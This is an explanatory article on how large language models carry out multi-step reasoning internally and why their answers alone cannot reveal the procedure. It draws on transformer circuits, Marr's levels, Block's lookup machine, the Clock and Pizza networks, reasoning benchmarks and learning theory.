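# The Internal Mechanisms of Multi-Step Reasoning in Large Language Models

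## What counts as multi-step reasoning, and where in a language model could it happen?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them for tasks that take several steps, such as doing sums, writing proofs, making plans and inferring one fact from others. The mechanism behind an answer is the causal process inside the model that produces it from the question. Training creates this process by automatically setting the billions of numbers in the network, so no programmer wrote it and no one knows quite how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

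Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, define multi-step reasoning as drawing a conclusion through a series of intermediate steps, each of which builds on the one before. A problem therefore calls for multi-step reasoning when a later step needs the result of an earlier one as its input. Naming the capital of France and then the capital of Japan doesn't qualify, because neither answer depends on the other and both could be found at the same time.

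### Two small problems

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, includes two examples small enough to analyze completely.

The first example is the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A step-by-step solver first works out that the animal is a spider, then recalls that a spider has eight legs. The second step requires "spider", a word that appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it requires combining two facts, and they call the unstated middle item the bridge entity.

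The second is an arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The solver needs two intermediate results, 21 and then 42, before reaching 49.

A shortcut is a route to the right answer that skips the steps the question seems to require. In the spider example, a network could learn to go straight from "legs" and "webs" to "eight" without representing a spider, because plenty of text mentions webs, legs and the number eight close together. Pan and colleagues call this kind of direct link from the start of the question to its end a factual shortcut. The sum would have an equivalent if the whole expression and its answer appeared in the training text.

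Other shortcuts depend on how a problem is laid out. A solver that ignores brackets and works from left to right gets the correct answer to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which is 49, and even produces the correct intermediate values, 21 and 42. If the same calculation is written as 7 + 2 × (4 + 17), the solver gets 53. It skips working out what the brackets require in both cases, but this causes an error only in the second, because the first already lists the operations in the correct order.

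Some other ways of computing 2 × (17 + 4) + 7 are harder to classify. A model could track only the last digit, which is 1 after adding 7 and 4, 2 after doubling, and 9 after adding 7. It could separately estimate the answer as about 2 × 20 + 7 = 47, then choose the nearby number that ends in 9, which is 49. This procedure has intermediate results, but they never include 21 or 42. A model could also multiply out the bracket, adding 2 × 17 + 7 = 41 and 2 × 4 = 8 to get 49, again without computing 21 or 42. The absence of 21 therefore does not by itself show that a model skipped the work, because it may have used different intermediate steps.

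### Inside the network

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model first splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents it (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model).

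At each token position the network keeps one running vector, the residual stream. A layer consists of two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each of them reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream at one position after *n* layers is

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where h₀ is the token's embedding and each a and m is the contribution of one attention block and one feed-forward block. It looks like a plain sum, but every term depends on what the stream contained when the block read it, and so a later term can build on an earlier one. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel with a memory. What one layer adds stays available to all the layers above it, unless one of them actively cancels it. Components have no other way to pass information to each other, a point that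 *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition.

The two blocks do different jobs. An attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. For the token at position *i*, a head computes

outputᵢ = W · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ

where xⱼ is the stream at position *j*, the weights Aᵢⱼ set how much the head takes from each position, and the matrix W sets what it takes and in what form it delivers it. Where to look and what to copy are thus separate matters. The sum covers the current position and the ones before it, never the ones after.

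The feed-forward block, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), works on each position separately. It passes the vector at that position through a layer of simple units called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and adds the result to the stream at the same position. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to LLMs for researchers in other fields, these blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, the numbers set by training. Parameters stay the same from one question to the next, so any reasoning about spiders has to take place in the activations, the numbers that the network computes afresh for each input.

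After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This run, from input to next-token prediction, is called a forward pass. The program then picks a token, often the most probable one, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of asking a model who wrote *The Origin of Species*. One pass produces "Charles", which is added to the text and makes "Darwin" a likely result of the next pass. The loop ends when the model produces a special end-of-response token.

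### Three places for a step

A model has to keep an intermediate result somewhere until the next step uses it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the three possibilities in a transformer as directions on a grid, with the layers stacked upwards and the tokens running from left to right.

One direction is up, from layer to layer at a single position. Suppose attention heads have already gathered the numbers of the sum at the final "=" sign. One layer could then add a representation of 21 to the stream there, a higher layer could use the 21 and the 2 to add a representation of 42, and a third, still higher layer could produce 49. A block that uses the 21 has to be above the block that computes it.

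The second direction is rightward, from one token position to a later one. The spider sentence needs this. At "legs", the model has no information about which animal is meant, because attention cannot read from later positions, where "webs" appears. The model could identify the spider at "webs", where an MLP block might add the bridge entity to the stream. But the prediction is made at the last word, "is", so a head in some higher layer would have to carry "spider" there (or "eight", if the model has already retrieved the number), along with the fact that the question is about legs. The architecture also allows the model to gather "animal", "spins" and "webs" at the last position and do everything there.

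In both directions, information can move only from lower layers to higher ones. A head reads what lower layers have written, so a result that first appears in layer 60 can reach layer 61 at the same position or a later one, but it cannot return to layer 5. If the parameters that link spiders to eight legs sit below the layer where "spider" first appears, the model cannot apply them to that result for the rest of the pass.

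A language model can return a result from its later layers to its earlier ones by writing it as a token. If the model produces "spider" or "21", that token enters the first layer as a new embedding, and all the layers can work on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this is the only path from later layers to earlier ones in a standard transformer. Writing also allows more sequential computation. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) notes that writing T tokens sends the input through T forward passes in sequence, while an immediate answer gets one. Each pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps a model can take without writing.

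A written token carries much less information than an internal vector can hold. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts a token at about 15 bits and a vector of 2,560 numbers, at 16 bits each, at 40,960 bits. The second figure is storage space, not the amount of information a model actually packs into the vector. Still, when a model writes "21", the token passes on the number but not whatever else the top layer held at that moment, such as a close second candidate. Attention heads at the new position can also read the residual streams at all earlier positions, so the next pass has access to more than the written text.

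### Silent and written reasoning

In explicit reasoning, the model writes out its steps as text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In implicit reasoning, also called latent reasoning, the steps stay in the model's activations. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu et al., 2025) describes both as a two-stage process in which the model produces a trace from the question *x*, then an answer from *x* and the trace. The trace is a series of sentences, y₁ to y_T, in explicit reasoning. In implicit reasoning it is a series of internal states, h₁ to h_L, and the model outputs only the answer.

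Written and silent reasoning are less separate than the shared formula suggests. A model might write "4 + 17 = 21, so the answer is 49", showing the addition but doing the rest of the calculation silently. Even when a model writes out every step, it runs at least one forward pass per token, and the computation inside those passes has to determine that "21" comes after the equals sign. A chain of thought can therefore shorten the silent parts of the reasoning but not eliminate them.

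Li and colleagues also use "implicit reasoning" for systems specially built or trained to reason without words. One design feeds the network's final internal vector back in as the next input, with no token in between. This gives information a second route from the top layer back to the bottom, and the vector can carry far more than a token can. Ordinary LLMs lack this route, so their implicit reasoning can only pass information up through the layers and right to later token positions.

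A reasoning model is an LLM that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Early examples are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Before them, users could get a similar effect by putting worked solutions in the prompt for the model to imitate. Developers now train models to do this, mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful responses more likely. A reasoning model still produces one token per forward pass and can carry out a step in the same three places, but it uses the third much more.

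### What, how, and with which parts

The question of how a model got to 49 can mean three things. The first is what the model answers, to this sum and to others like it. The second is what procedure it follows. It might add, double and add again, or it might combine a last digit with a rough size. The third is how the network carries out that procedure, in which layers and at which positions. Only the second and third questions are about mechanism.

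The neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar distinction in 1982 for any system that processes information, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) applies it to LLMs. Marr's computational level covers the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures the system uses, and the implementation level covers how these are physically realised. In an ordinary computer, the three levels correspond to the specification, the program and the hardware (Love, 2015).

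| Question | Nearest of Marr's levels | Legs on the web-spinner | (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model answer? | Computational | 8 | 49 |
| What procedure does it follow? | Algorithmic | Find the animal, then its legs; or go straight from "webs" and "legs" to "eight" | Compute 21, 42, 49; or combine last digit and rough size |
| How does the network carry it out? | Implementation | Which layers add "spider", and which heads move it to "is" | Which blocks compute 21, and which later ones read it |

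The fit is loosest in the top row. Marr's own example was a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order their items are rung up in, and arithmetic is the theory that captures this expectation. A model that gets one sum in fifty wrong is still given an arithmetic problem, but arithmetic doesn't exactly describe its answers. Ku and colleagues also begin their computational analysis from what training optimises the model to do, which is to predict the next token, and adding numbers correctly is at most a means to that.

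It is also not obvious where the lower rows divide. If a head copies "spider" from the position of "webs" to the position of "is", that could count as a step in the procedure (fetch the animal) or as a detail of the wiring. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" for LLMs, in which any line between levels has to be argued for. Love has similar doubts about brains. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that Marr's levels are ways of analysing a system and not layers of parts within parts, so it would be a mistake to divide them by size, with the whole model at the top and single neurons at the bottom. All three questions make sense for a single attention head: what it delivers, by what rule, and through which weights.

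The questions also require different evidence. Psychologists have long inferred procedures from behaviour alone, using reaction times and patterns of error, and Ku and colleagues recommend that researchers try the same with LLMs. To learn how the network carries out a procedure, researchers have to read its activations with small classifiers called probes and alter them to see whether the answer changes.

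## Why do answers alone not show how a model reasons?

Suppose a model answers 49 to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and gets a thousand similar sums right as well. It is tempting to conclude that it adds, doubles and adds again. That doesn't follow, and the argument against it is short:

1. Different procedures can compute the same function, meaning the same pairing of inputs with outputs.
2. A test observes only the function. The tester enters a question and marks the answer.
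3. So a test score does not identify the procedure.

Many procedures can compute the same function. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher David Buller discusses a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. It could be computing (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, or it could be computing the same product and then adding 2n − n. The two programs agree on every input because 2n − n equals n, but only the second does a doubling and an extra subtraction. Anyone can pad a program with steps that cancel out, so a function that has one procedure has indefinitely many. Procedures can also differ without padding. For example, we can work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by going from 21 to 42 to 49, or by multiplying out the bracket and adding 8, 34 and 7. These two methods agree on every sum of that form.

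A real test covers only a small sample of the possible inputs, so its results may not even show which function the system computes. Someone who tried only the numbers 1 to 5 on Buller's computer would think it repeated whatever number it received.

Buller, following the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, calls two procedures weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if their intermediate states also match one to one and occur in the same order. A test score is evidence of weak equivalence at most, but showing that a model really adds, doubles and adds again requires evidence of strong equivalence.

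Pylyshyn's *What is Cognitive Science?* uses an example to show that perfectly predicting a system's behaviour can reveal little about how it works. A sealed box emits single and double electrical spikes. The double spike nearly always comes before the single, and the order reverses only after a certain longer pattern. An observer could write a program that reproduces all this and still know almost nothing about the box, which is transmitting English words in Morse code. The single spike is *e*, the double is *i*, and the longer pattern is *c*, so the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". This rule comes from English, and the regularity would disappear if the same box sent German. Language models learn from human text, so a regularity in their answers may likewise come from the text and reveal little about the model's mechanism.

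### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block considered an extreme case of the gap between behaviour and procedure. He argued against the view that conversational intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

Two people could type an enormous but finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers going through them all and keeping those in which the second party's remarks are all sensible. A machine stores this list. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of those. The machine can reply sensibly for the whole hour, but Block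 says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

Block argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, because the view he is attacking is a claim about what intelligence *is*. This is his reply to the obvious objection that the machine would be too large. He takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences per hour. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible one-hour conversations, more than there are particles in the universe.

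That reply is enough for the philosophical purpose, but a researcher studying an actual model needs more than logical possibility. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many for a network with hundreds of billions of parameters to store each sum separately. A model that reliably adds randomly chosen ten-digit numbers therefore can't be relying on lookup alone, but a mixture of lookup and other methods remains a serious possibility. Block suggests a hybrid machine with a smaller store of conversations and a bag of tricks, such as the keyword spotting that let a simple 1960s program pass for a psychiatrist. A language model could similarly recall some answers, guess others from surface cues, and compute the rest.

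*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the relevant defect in his machine lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner process.

That dispute is about what counts as intelligence. The argument about procedures rests only on the weaker claim that a model can give the same answer by recalling it or by computing it.

### Pictures or descriptions

Block's machine and a thinking person differ in every step, but two systems can go through matching steps and still represent things in different forms. The psychologist John Anderson raised this subtler problem in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978). Psychologists at the time were arguing over whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as abstract descriptions, and Anderson argued that behaviour could not settle the question.

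The proof is simple. Describe a theory of the mind by three operations. E encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation, T transforms that representation, and D turns the result into a response, so that the response is D(T(E(S))). Now take any other form of representation that keeps all the same distinctions, and let f translate from the old form into the new one, with f⁻¹ translating back. Build a rival theory from

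E\* = f E, T\* = f T f⁻¹, D\* = D f⁻¹

When the three operations run in order, each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it:

D\* T\* E\* = D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E = D T E

The rival gives the same response as the original to every stimulus. It can also match the original's reaction times if its basic operations are fast enough to make up for the time spent translating.

In Anderson's example experiment, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. Under the picture theory, they mentally turn the letter, held as a grid of dots, upright in small steps. Under the description theory, they hold the letter as a list of lines and angles and change the number for its tilt in small steps. Both theories predict that people take longer to decide when the tilt is greater.

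Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions and listed five fallacies in the argument, to which Anderson replied a year later. In the proof, the rival passes through states that correspond one to one with the original's, so the two are strongly equivalent by Buller's definition. The theorem therefore leaves the form of the representation open, but it does not show that behaviour also fails to distinguish procedures with different steps. Anderson also allowed that parsimony, efficiency and especially physiology could help to choose between theories, though he thought decisive physiological data unlikely. People who study language models can record every activation, so they are better placed to choose, though they may still disagree about what the recordings mean.

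### One sum, two networks

Lookup machines and rival theories of imagery are thought experiments, but Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), found the same gap in real networks. They trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Their task used the equivalent of a 59-hour clock, but a 12-hour one is easier to follow.

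Many of the networks learned embeddings that place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each number *t* is at 30*t* degrees, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The sum 8 + 6 is 2 on this clock.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles. A network has the coordinates of the two points and not the angles themselves, so it uses the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

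With x = 240° and y = 180°, these give the point (0.5, 0.87), which lies at 60°. This angle is 420° minus a full turn of 360°, and it is the position of 2.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average of (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0) is (−0.75, −0.43), a point inside the circle at 210°. Other pairs of numbers that add up to 2 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, though some, such as the midpoint of 3 and 11 at 30°, are on the opposite side. Around each such line is a pair of facing slices, like slices of a pizza, and the network only has to identify which pair of slices contains the midpoint. It can do this by doubling the midpoint's direction, since 2 × 210° and 2 × 30° both come to 60° after removing full turns.

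| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Pizza: distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 60° | 210° | 0.87 |
| 3 + 11 = 2 | 60° | 30° | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 240° | none | 0 |

The last row shows the weakness of the Pizza method. Opposite numbers have their midpoint at the exact centre, where all the slices meet, so 1 + 7 looks the same as 2 + 8. The formulas for the score that each method gives to a candidate answer *c* show this too. With w for the angle between neighbouring numbers, they are

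Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Trained networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on the others. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. The intact Pizza network and the Clock network both got all 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums right, so their answers were identical.

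The two networks differed in their attention. The Clock network had ordinary attention, while the researchers had fixed the Pizza network's attention weights at a constant. The Clock method has to multiply one input by the other, which attention can do. The Pizza method instead uses absolute values, which feed-forward layers compute easily, and relies on the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. As the researchers moved from constant to ordinary attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock. Some networks used neither method, and only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged their numbers in circles.

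Zhong and colleagues could tell the methods apart because they looked at more than the answers. The Pizza network's score for the correct answer depended on the distance between the two inputs, as the formula predicts, while the Clock network's mostly did not. They also measured how the scores responded to small changes in each input's embedding. The responses to changes in the two inputs were almost identical in the Pizza network (99% similarity) and quite different in the Clock network (33%). Because the scores are a kind of output, a tester who could see them might have noticed the difference from outside, but could not have done so from the answers alone.

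Clock and Pizza networks can count as one algorithm or two, depending on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If so, they are different implementations of a single, more abstract procedure, and the answers alone do not reveal that either.

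### Altered sums and growing puzzles

Language models are far larger than these networks, and nobody can test them on every input. There are many reasoning benchmarks, but Hoveyda, Kareem and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Diverse Reasoning Procedures in Foundation Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* that understanding of the mechanisms behind the results remains limited. In two studies, Apple researchers tried to learn more from models' behaviour by changing the questions in a controlled way.

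In *GSM-Symbolic*, published in October 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. A model that works through the steps should do about equally well on all of them. Many models scored lower on the new versions than on the original problems, and their scores varied from one set of versions to another. Scores dropped most, by up to 65%, when the researchers added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The researchers suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

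Critics replied that chance could explain many of the smaller drops and that larger numbers in the new versions made the arithmetic harder. The kiwi answer is also poor evidence that a model skips steps. To reach 185, a model most plausibly doubles 44, adds the three days together and subtracts five. The arithmetic is correct but based on a misreading of the problem. A pupil might make the same mistake, since schoolbook problems rarely include irrelevant details.

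In the second study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be raised gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 10 need 1,023. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less before answering, although they had room to write more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

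Alex Lawsen, writing with Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected that the test required models to print every move, and that long solutions exceed the output limit. When asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models could write one. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles are impossible, since a boat that holds three cannot get six or more pairs across under the rules. The test still counted these puzzles as failures.

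The second objection is decisive for the puzzles it covers, but the first explains only part of the result. At ten tokens a move, a solution for 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, more than the models' limit of 64,000, but one for 8 disks would take about 2,500. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests later in 2025 and found that models still had trouble at around 8 disks, even when they could give the solution in stages. With the impossible river crossings left out, however, the models solved ones with more than 100 pairs.

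Even a real collapse in accuracy doesn't prove that a model lacks the right procedure. Suppose a model follows the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi but gets one move in a thousand wrong, at random, and never corrects itself. It would solve 88% of puzzles with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12, even though its method stays the same. But an equal chance of error at every move can't explain every failure. One of the models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved Hanoi puzzles of 31 moves but failed a solvable river crossing of 11. The researchers suspected that the training data contained few examples of the larger river crossings.

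These findings are about models from 2024 and 2025. Developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones, and grade-school word problems are no longer difficult for the leading systems, so the old failures don't establish the limits of current models. Current successes also don't show how the models reach their answers. A model that now solves the Tower of Hanoi may carry out the method move by move, or it may have learned from the many solutions available.

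### What behaviour can rule out

Behavioural evidence can still be much more informative than a single score. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a textbook chapter, lists several kinds that psychologists use to test theories of hidden processes, including errors and the relative difficulty of different problems. Altering the questions can also rule out a procedure. Pan and colleagues describe models that solved arithmetic problems as though the order of operations made no difference. This worked on problems with a fixed layout but failed when researchers shuffled the premises, so the models were not using a procedure that tracks the order correctly.

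Errors can be just as informative. The correct answer to 7 + 2 × (4 + 17) is 49. A model that combines a correct last digit with a rough estimate should sometimes answer 39 or 59, but rarely 48. A model that ignores the brackets and works from left to right should answer 53.

Response times can also help distinguish procedures. Buller cites a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people saw a list of one to six digits and then decided whether a given digit had been on it. They took longer when the list was longer, which suggests that they went through it item by item. But the digit's position made no difference, which suggests that they went through the whole list even after finding a match. This kind of evidence is harder to get with language models. Every forward pass runs through the same layers, so an answer that takes three unwritten steps need not take longer than an answer that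 takes one. The number of tokens a model writes before it answers does vary.

For many purposes, only the function a network computes matters. Someone who needs sums on a 59-hour clock can check all 3,481 possible sums and then use either network. A mathematician who has checked a proof doesn't need to know how a model found it.

All of this is right, but behaviour rules out procedures only when combined with assumptions about internal processing. Sternberg's conclusion assumes that each comparison takes time and that people don't make all the comparisons at once, at a speed that depends on the length of the list. The case against lookup assumes that storage is limited. Block makes a similar point about a proposal to define intelligence as responding sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. The proposal would exclude the lookup machine only by adding a condition on its internal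 processing, which Block had said a definition of intelligence needs.

The procedure also matters when a user cannot check every input, or when the system changes. The Clock and Pizza networks give identical answers while they are intact. When each is reduced to a single circle, the Pizza network fails completely at certain distances between the two numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy does not depend on that distance.

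## Can a reasoner be reconstructed from its outputs?

Reconstructing a reasoner from a large file of questions and a language model's answers could mean matching the answers in the file, predicting the model's answers to new questions, or recovering the process that produced the answers. Matching requires only a copy of the file. Recovering the process may be impossible even with every answer, since the Clock and Pizza networks agreed on all 3,481 sums but computed them differently. Prediction is between the two in difficulty, and most of the theory and experiments are about it.

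### A thousand answers out of a million

If each yes/no question consists of 20 bits, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible questions. A file of answers to 1,000 of them leaves the other 1,047,576 answers undetermined. Each way of filling those in gives a different function that fits the file, so 2¹⁰⁴⁷⁵⁷⁶ functions fit. For any question outside the file, exactly half of these functions return yes, so the data alone give no reason to predict yes over no.

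The learner therefore has to assume something that favours some functions over others. For example, it could assume that the model checks whether an odd number of bits in some unknown set are on. There are 2²⁰ rules of this kind, and 20 questions, each with a single bit on, will identify the right one. But if the model follows another kind of rule, the learner will still infer an odd-number rule from the same 20 questions, and its predictions may be no better than guesses.

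A weaker assumption is that the rule is short. Suppose there are N candidate rules, and the learner keeps those that agree with m answers to randomly chosen questions. The probability that the survivors include a rule with an error rate above ε is at most

N(1 − ε)ᵐ

At most 2¹⁰⁰ rules can fit in 100 bits. The chance that any of them fits 1,000 answers despite being wrong on more than 10% of questions is at most 2¹⁰⁰ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁵², which is less than one in a thousand trillion. A 100-bit rule that fits all 1,000 answers is therefore almost certainly right about at least 90% of new questions, provided they come from the same source as the old ones.

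### Experiments on a sealed machine

Asking the model more questions doesn't remove the need for assumptions. Edward Moore proved a version of this in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to its next state, and the state determines the output. An experimenter can choose inputs and read outputs but can't see the states. Moore showed that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would give the same results in that experiment but different results in some other experiment.

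A rival machine can count its inputs, copy the original for as long as the experiment lasts, and then do something else. Counting takes extra states, so an experimenter who knows the maximum number of states can rule out rivals that need more. Moore showed that a finite experiment can then determine how the machine behaves, provided that the machine can get from any state to any other. The experiment may have to be very long. For example, a lock that opens only after one particular sequence of 20 binary digits has few states, but finding the sequence can take a million attempts.

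A language model is also a finite device, but the bound on its size is far too large to help. Questioning alone can't rule out that some untested phrase would change the model's behaviour.

Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987) does much better than Moore's experimenter because it gets more help. It learns finite automata, machines like Moore's that read a string of letters and then accept or reject it. The learner can ask a teacher two kinds of question, as the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* explains. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the automaton accepts a particular string. In an equivalence query, the learner guesses the whole automaton, and the teacher either confirms the guess or gives a counterexample, a string on which the guess is wrong.

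Suppose the automaton accepts strings of the letter *a* whose length is a multiple of three. The learner finds that the automaton accepts the empty string and rejects *a* and *aa*, so it guesses that the automaton accepts only the empty string. The teacher gives *aaa* as a counterexample. The learner had treated *a* and *aa* as equivalent, but adding another *a* produces an accepted string only from *aa*, so the learner adds that test to its table.

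| String so far | Accepted? | Accepted after one more *a*? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | No |
| *a* | No | No |
| *aa* | No | Yes |
| *aaa* | Yes | No |

There are three different rows, so the learner needs three states. The row for *aaa* matches the row for the empty string, so the machine is back where it started. The new guess is correct. *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016) explains that L\* runs in time polynomial in the number of states of the smallest correct automaton. L\* therefore avoids the exponential search that a lock would otherwise require.

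L\* finds the smallest automaton with the right behaviour, which may differ from the one that produced the behaviour. It treats two histories as the same state whenever no test separates them, so if the real device has ten redundant states, L\* will merge them. Although L\* is very successful, it recovers the function the device computes, not the process the device uses to compute it.

A researcher can ask a language model as many membership queries as the budget allows, but there is no teacher to supply counterexamples. Random tests can partly replace the teacher, and *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares the two. If a guess is wrong on 1% of inputs, 500 random tests will miss the error less than 1% of the time, but they will almost certainly miss an error that affects one input in a billion. In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used L\* to extract automata from small recurrent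 networks, an older type of language model. They found counterexamples by comparing each guess with the network's internal states, so their method needed access to more than the network's outputs.

### When examples are plentiful but learning is infeasible

A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. The formula for short rules implies that narrowing these down to an error rate of 10% would take a little over 100 billion yes/no answers. Developers train models on trillions of tokens, so getting that much data is possible. But the formula assumes that the learner can find a setting that fits the data, and the search may need too much computation.

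Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), proved that no efficient algorithm can learn certain simple functions from examples, if standard encryption is secure. In public-key encryption, Alice publishes a procedure that anyone can use to encrypt a message to her, and keeps secret the key that decrypts it. An eavesdropper, Eve, can encrypt messages of her own to produce as many examples of the decryption function as she likes, each pairing an encrypted message with its plain text. If Eve could learn the function from these examples, she could read Alice's messages. Yet the function is simple, in the sense that Alice can compute it quickly with the key.

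Kearns and Valiant showed that an efficient method of learning logical formulae, finite automata or constant-depth threshold circuits from examples would break the RSA cryptosystem. These circuits are simplified neural networks with a fixed number of layers. The result holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing, and whatever form its hypothesis takes.

L\* also learns finite automata efficiently, but it chooses its own questions, while Kearns and Valiant's learner gets only random examples. However, *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows that under similar cryptographic assumptions, formulae and constant-depth threshold circuits stay unpredictable even for a learner that can ask about any input.

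These results assume that problems such as factoring large numbers have no efficient solution. They also require the learner to succeed on every function in a class, whatever the source of its examples. So they show that some networks are infeasible to reconstruct from their answers, but not that any particular language model is one of them. Language models may be easier to reconstruct, because they were themselves produced by training on examples, and that training is unlikely to have found a decryption key.

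### Predicting a factoriser

Predicting the result of an ordinary calculation can also take a lot of computation. Suppose a program receives 8,633 and prints its prime factors, 89 and 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication, but predicting it requires some way to factorise 8,633, unless the predictor has the answer stored. Dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, would succeed on the 24th attempt.

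It can also use a different method from the program. The smallest square above 8,633 is 93² = 8,649, and the difference is 16, which is 4². Therefore

8,633 = 93² − 4² = (93 − 4)(93 + 4) = 89 × 97

If a program does 24 divisions, a predictor that uses this trick from Fermat will correctly predict its output without doing any of them.

A person who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" might have chosen the two primes first and multiplied them. A language model that reads the line from left to right has to predict the factors from the product, which is the harder direction. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky built an argument on this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), in reply to people who think that a system trained on human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. GPTs are OpenAI's language models. The argument goes roughly like this:

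1. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the word that actually comes next.
2. Some text is much harder to predict than to write. Besides lists of factors, Yudkowsky mentions the results sections of scientific papers, news reports of events that nobody foresaw, and passages that took their writers hours but that the model has to predict in a single pass per word.
3. So the reward doesn't run out when a model reaches the ability of the writers.

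Yudkowsky adds that he would be surprised if models came to think the way humans do, because their task is different from, and harder than, being a human.

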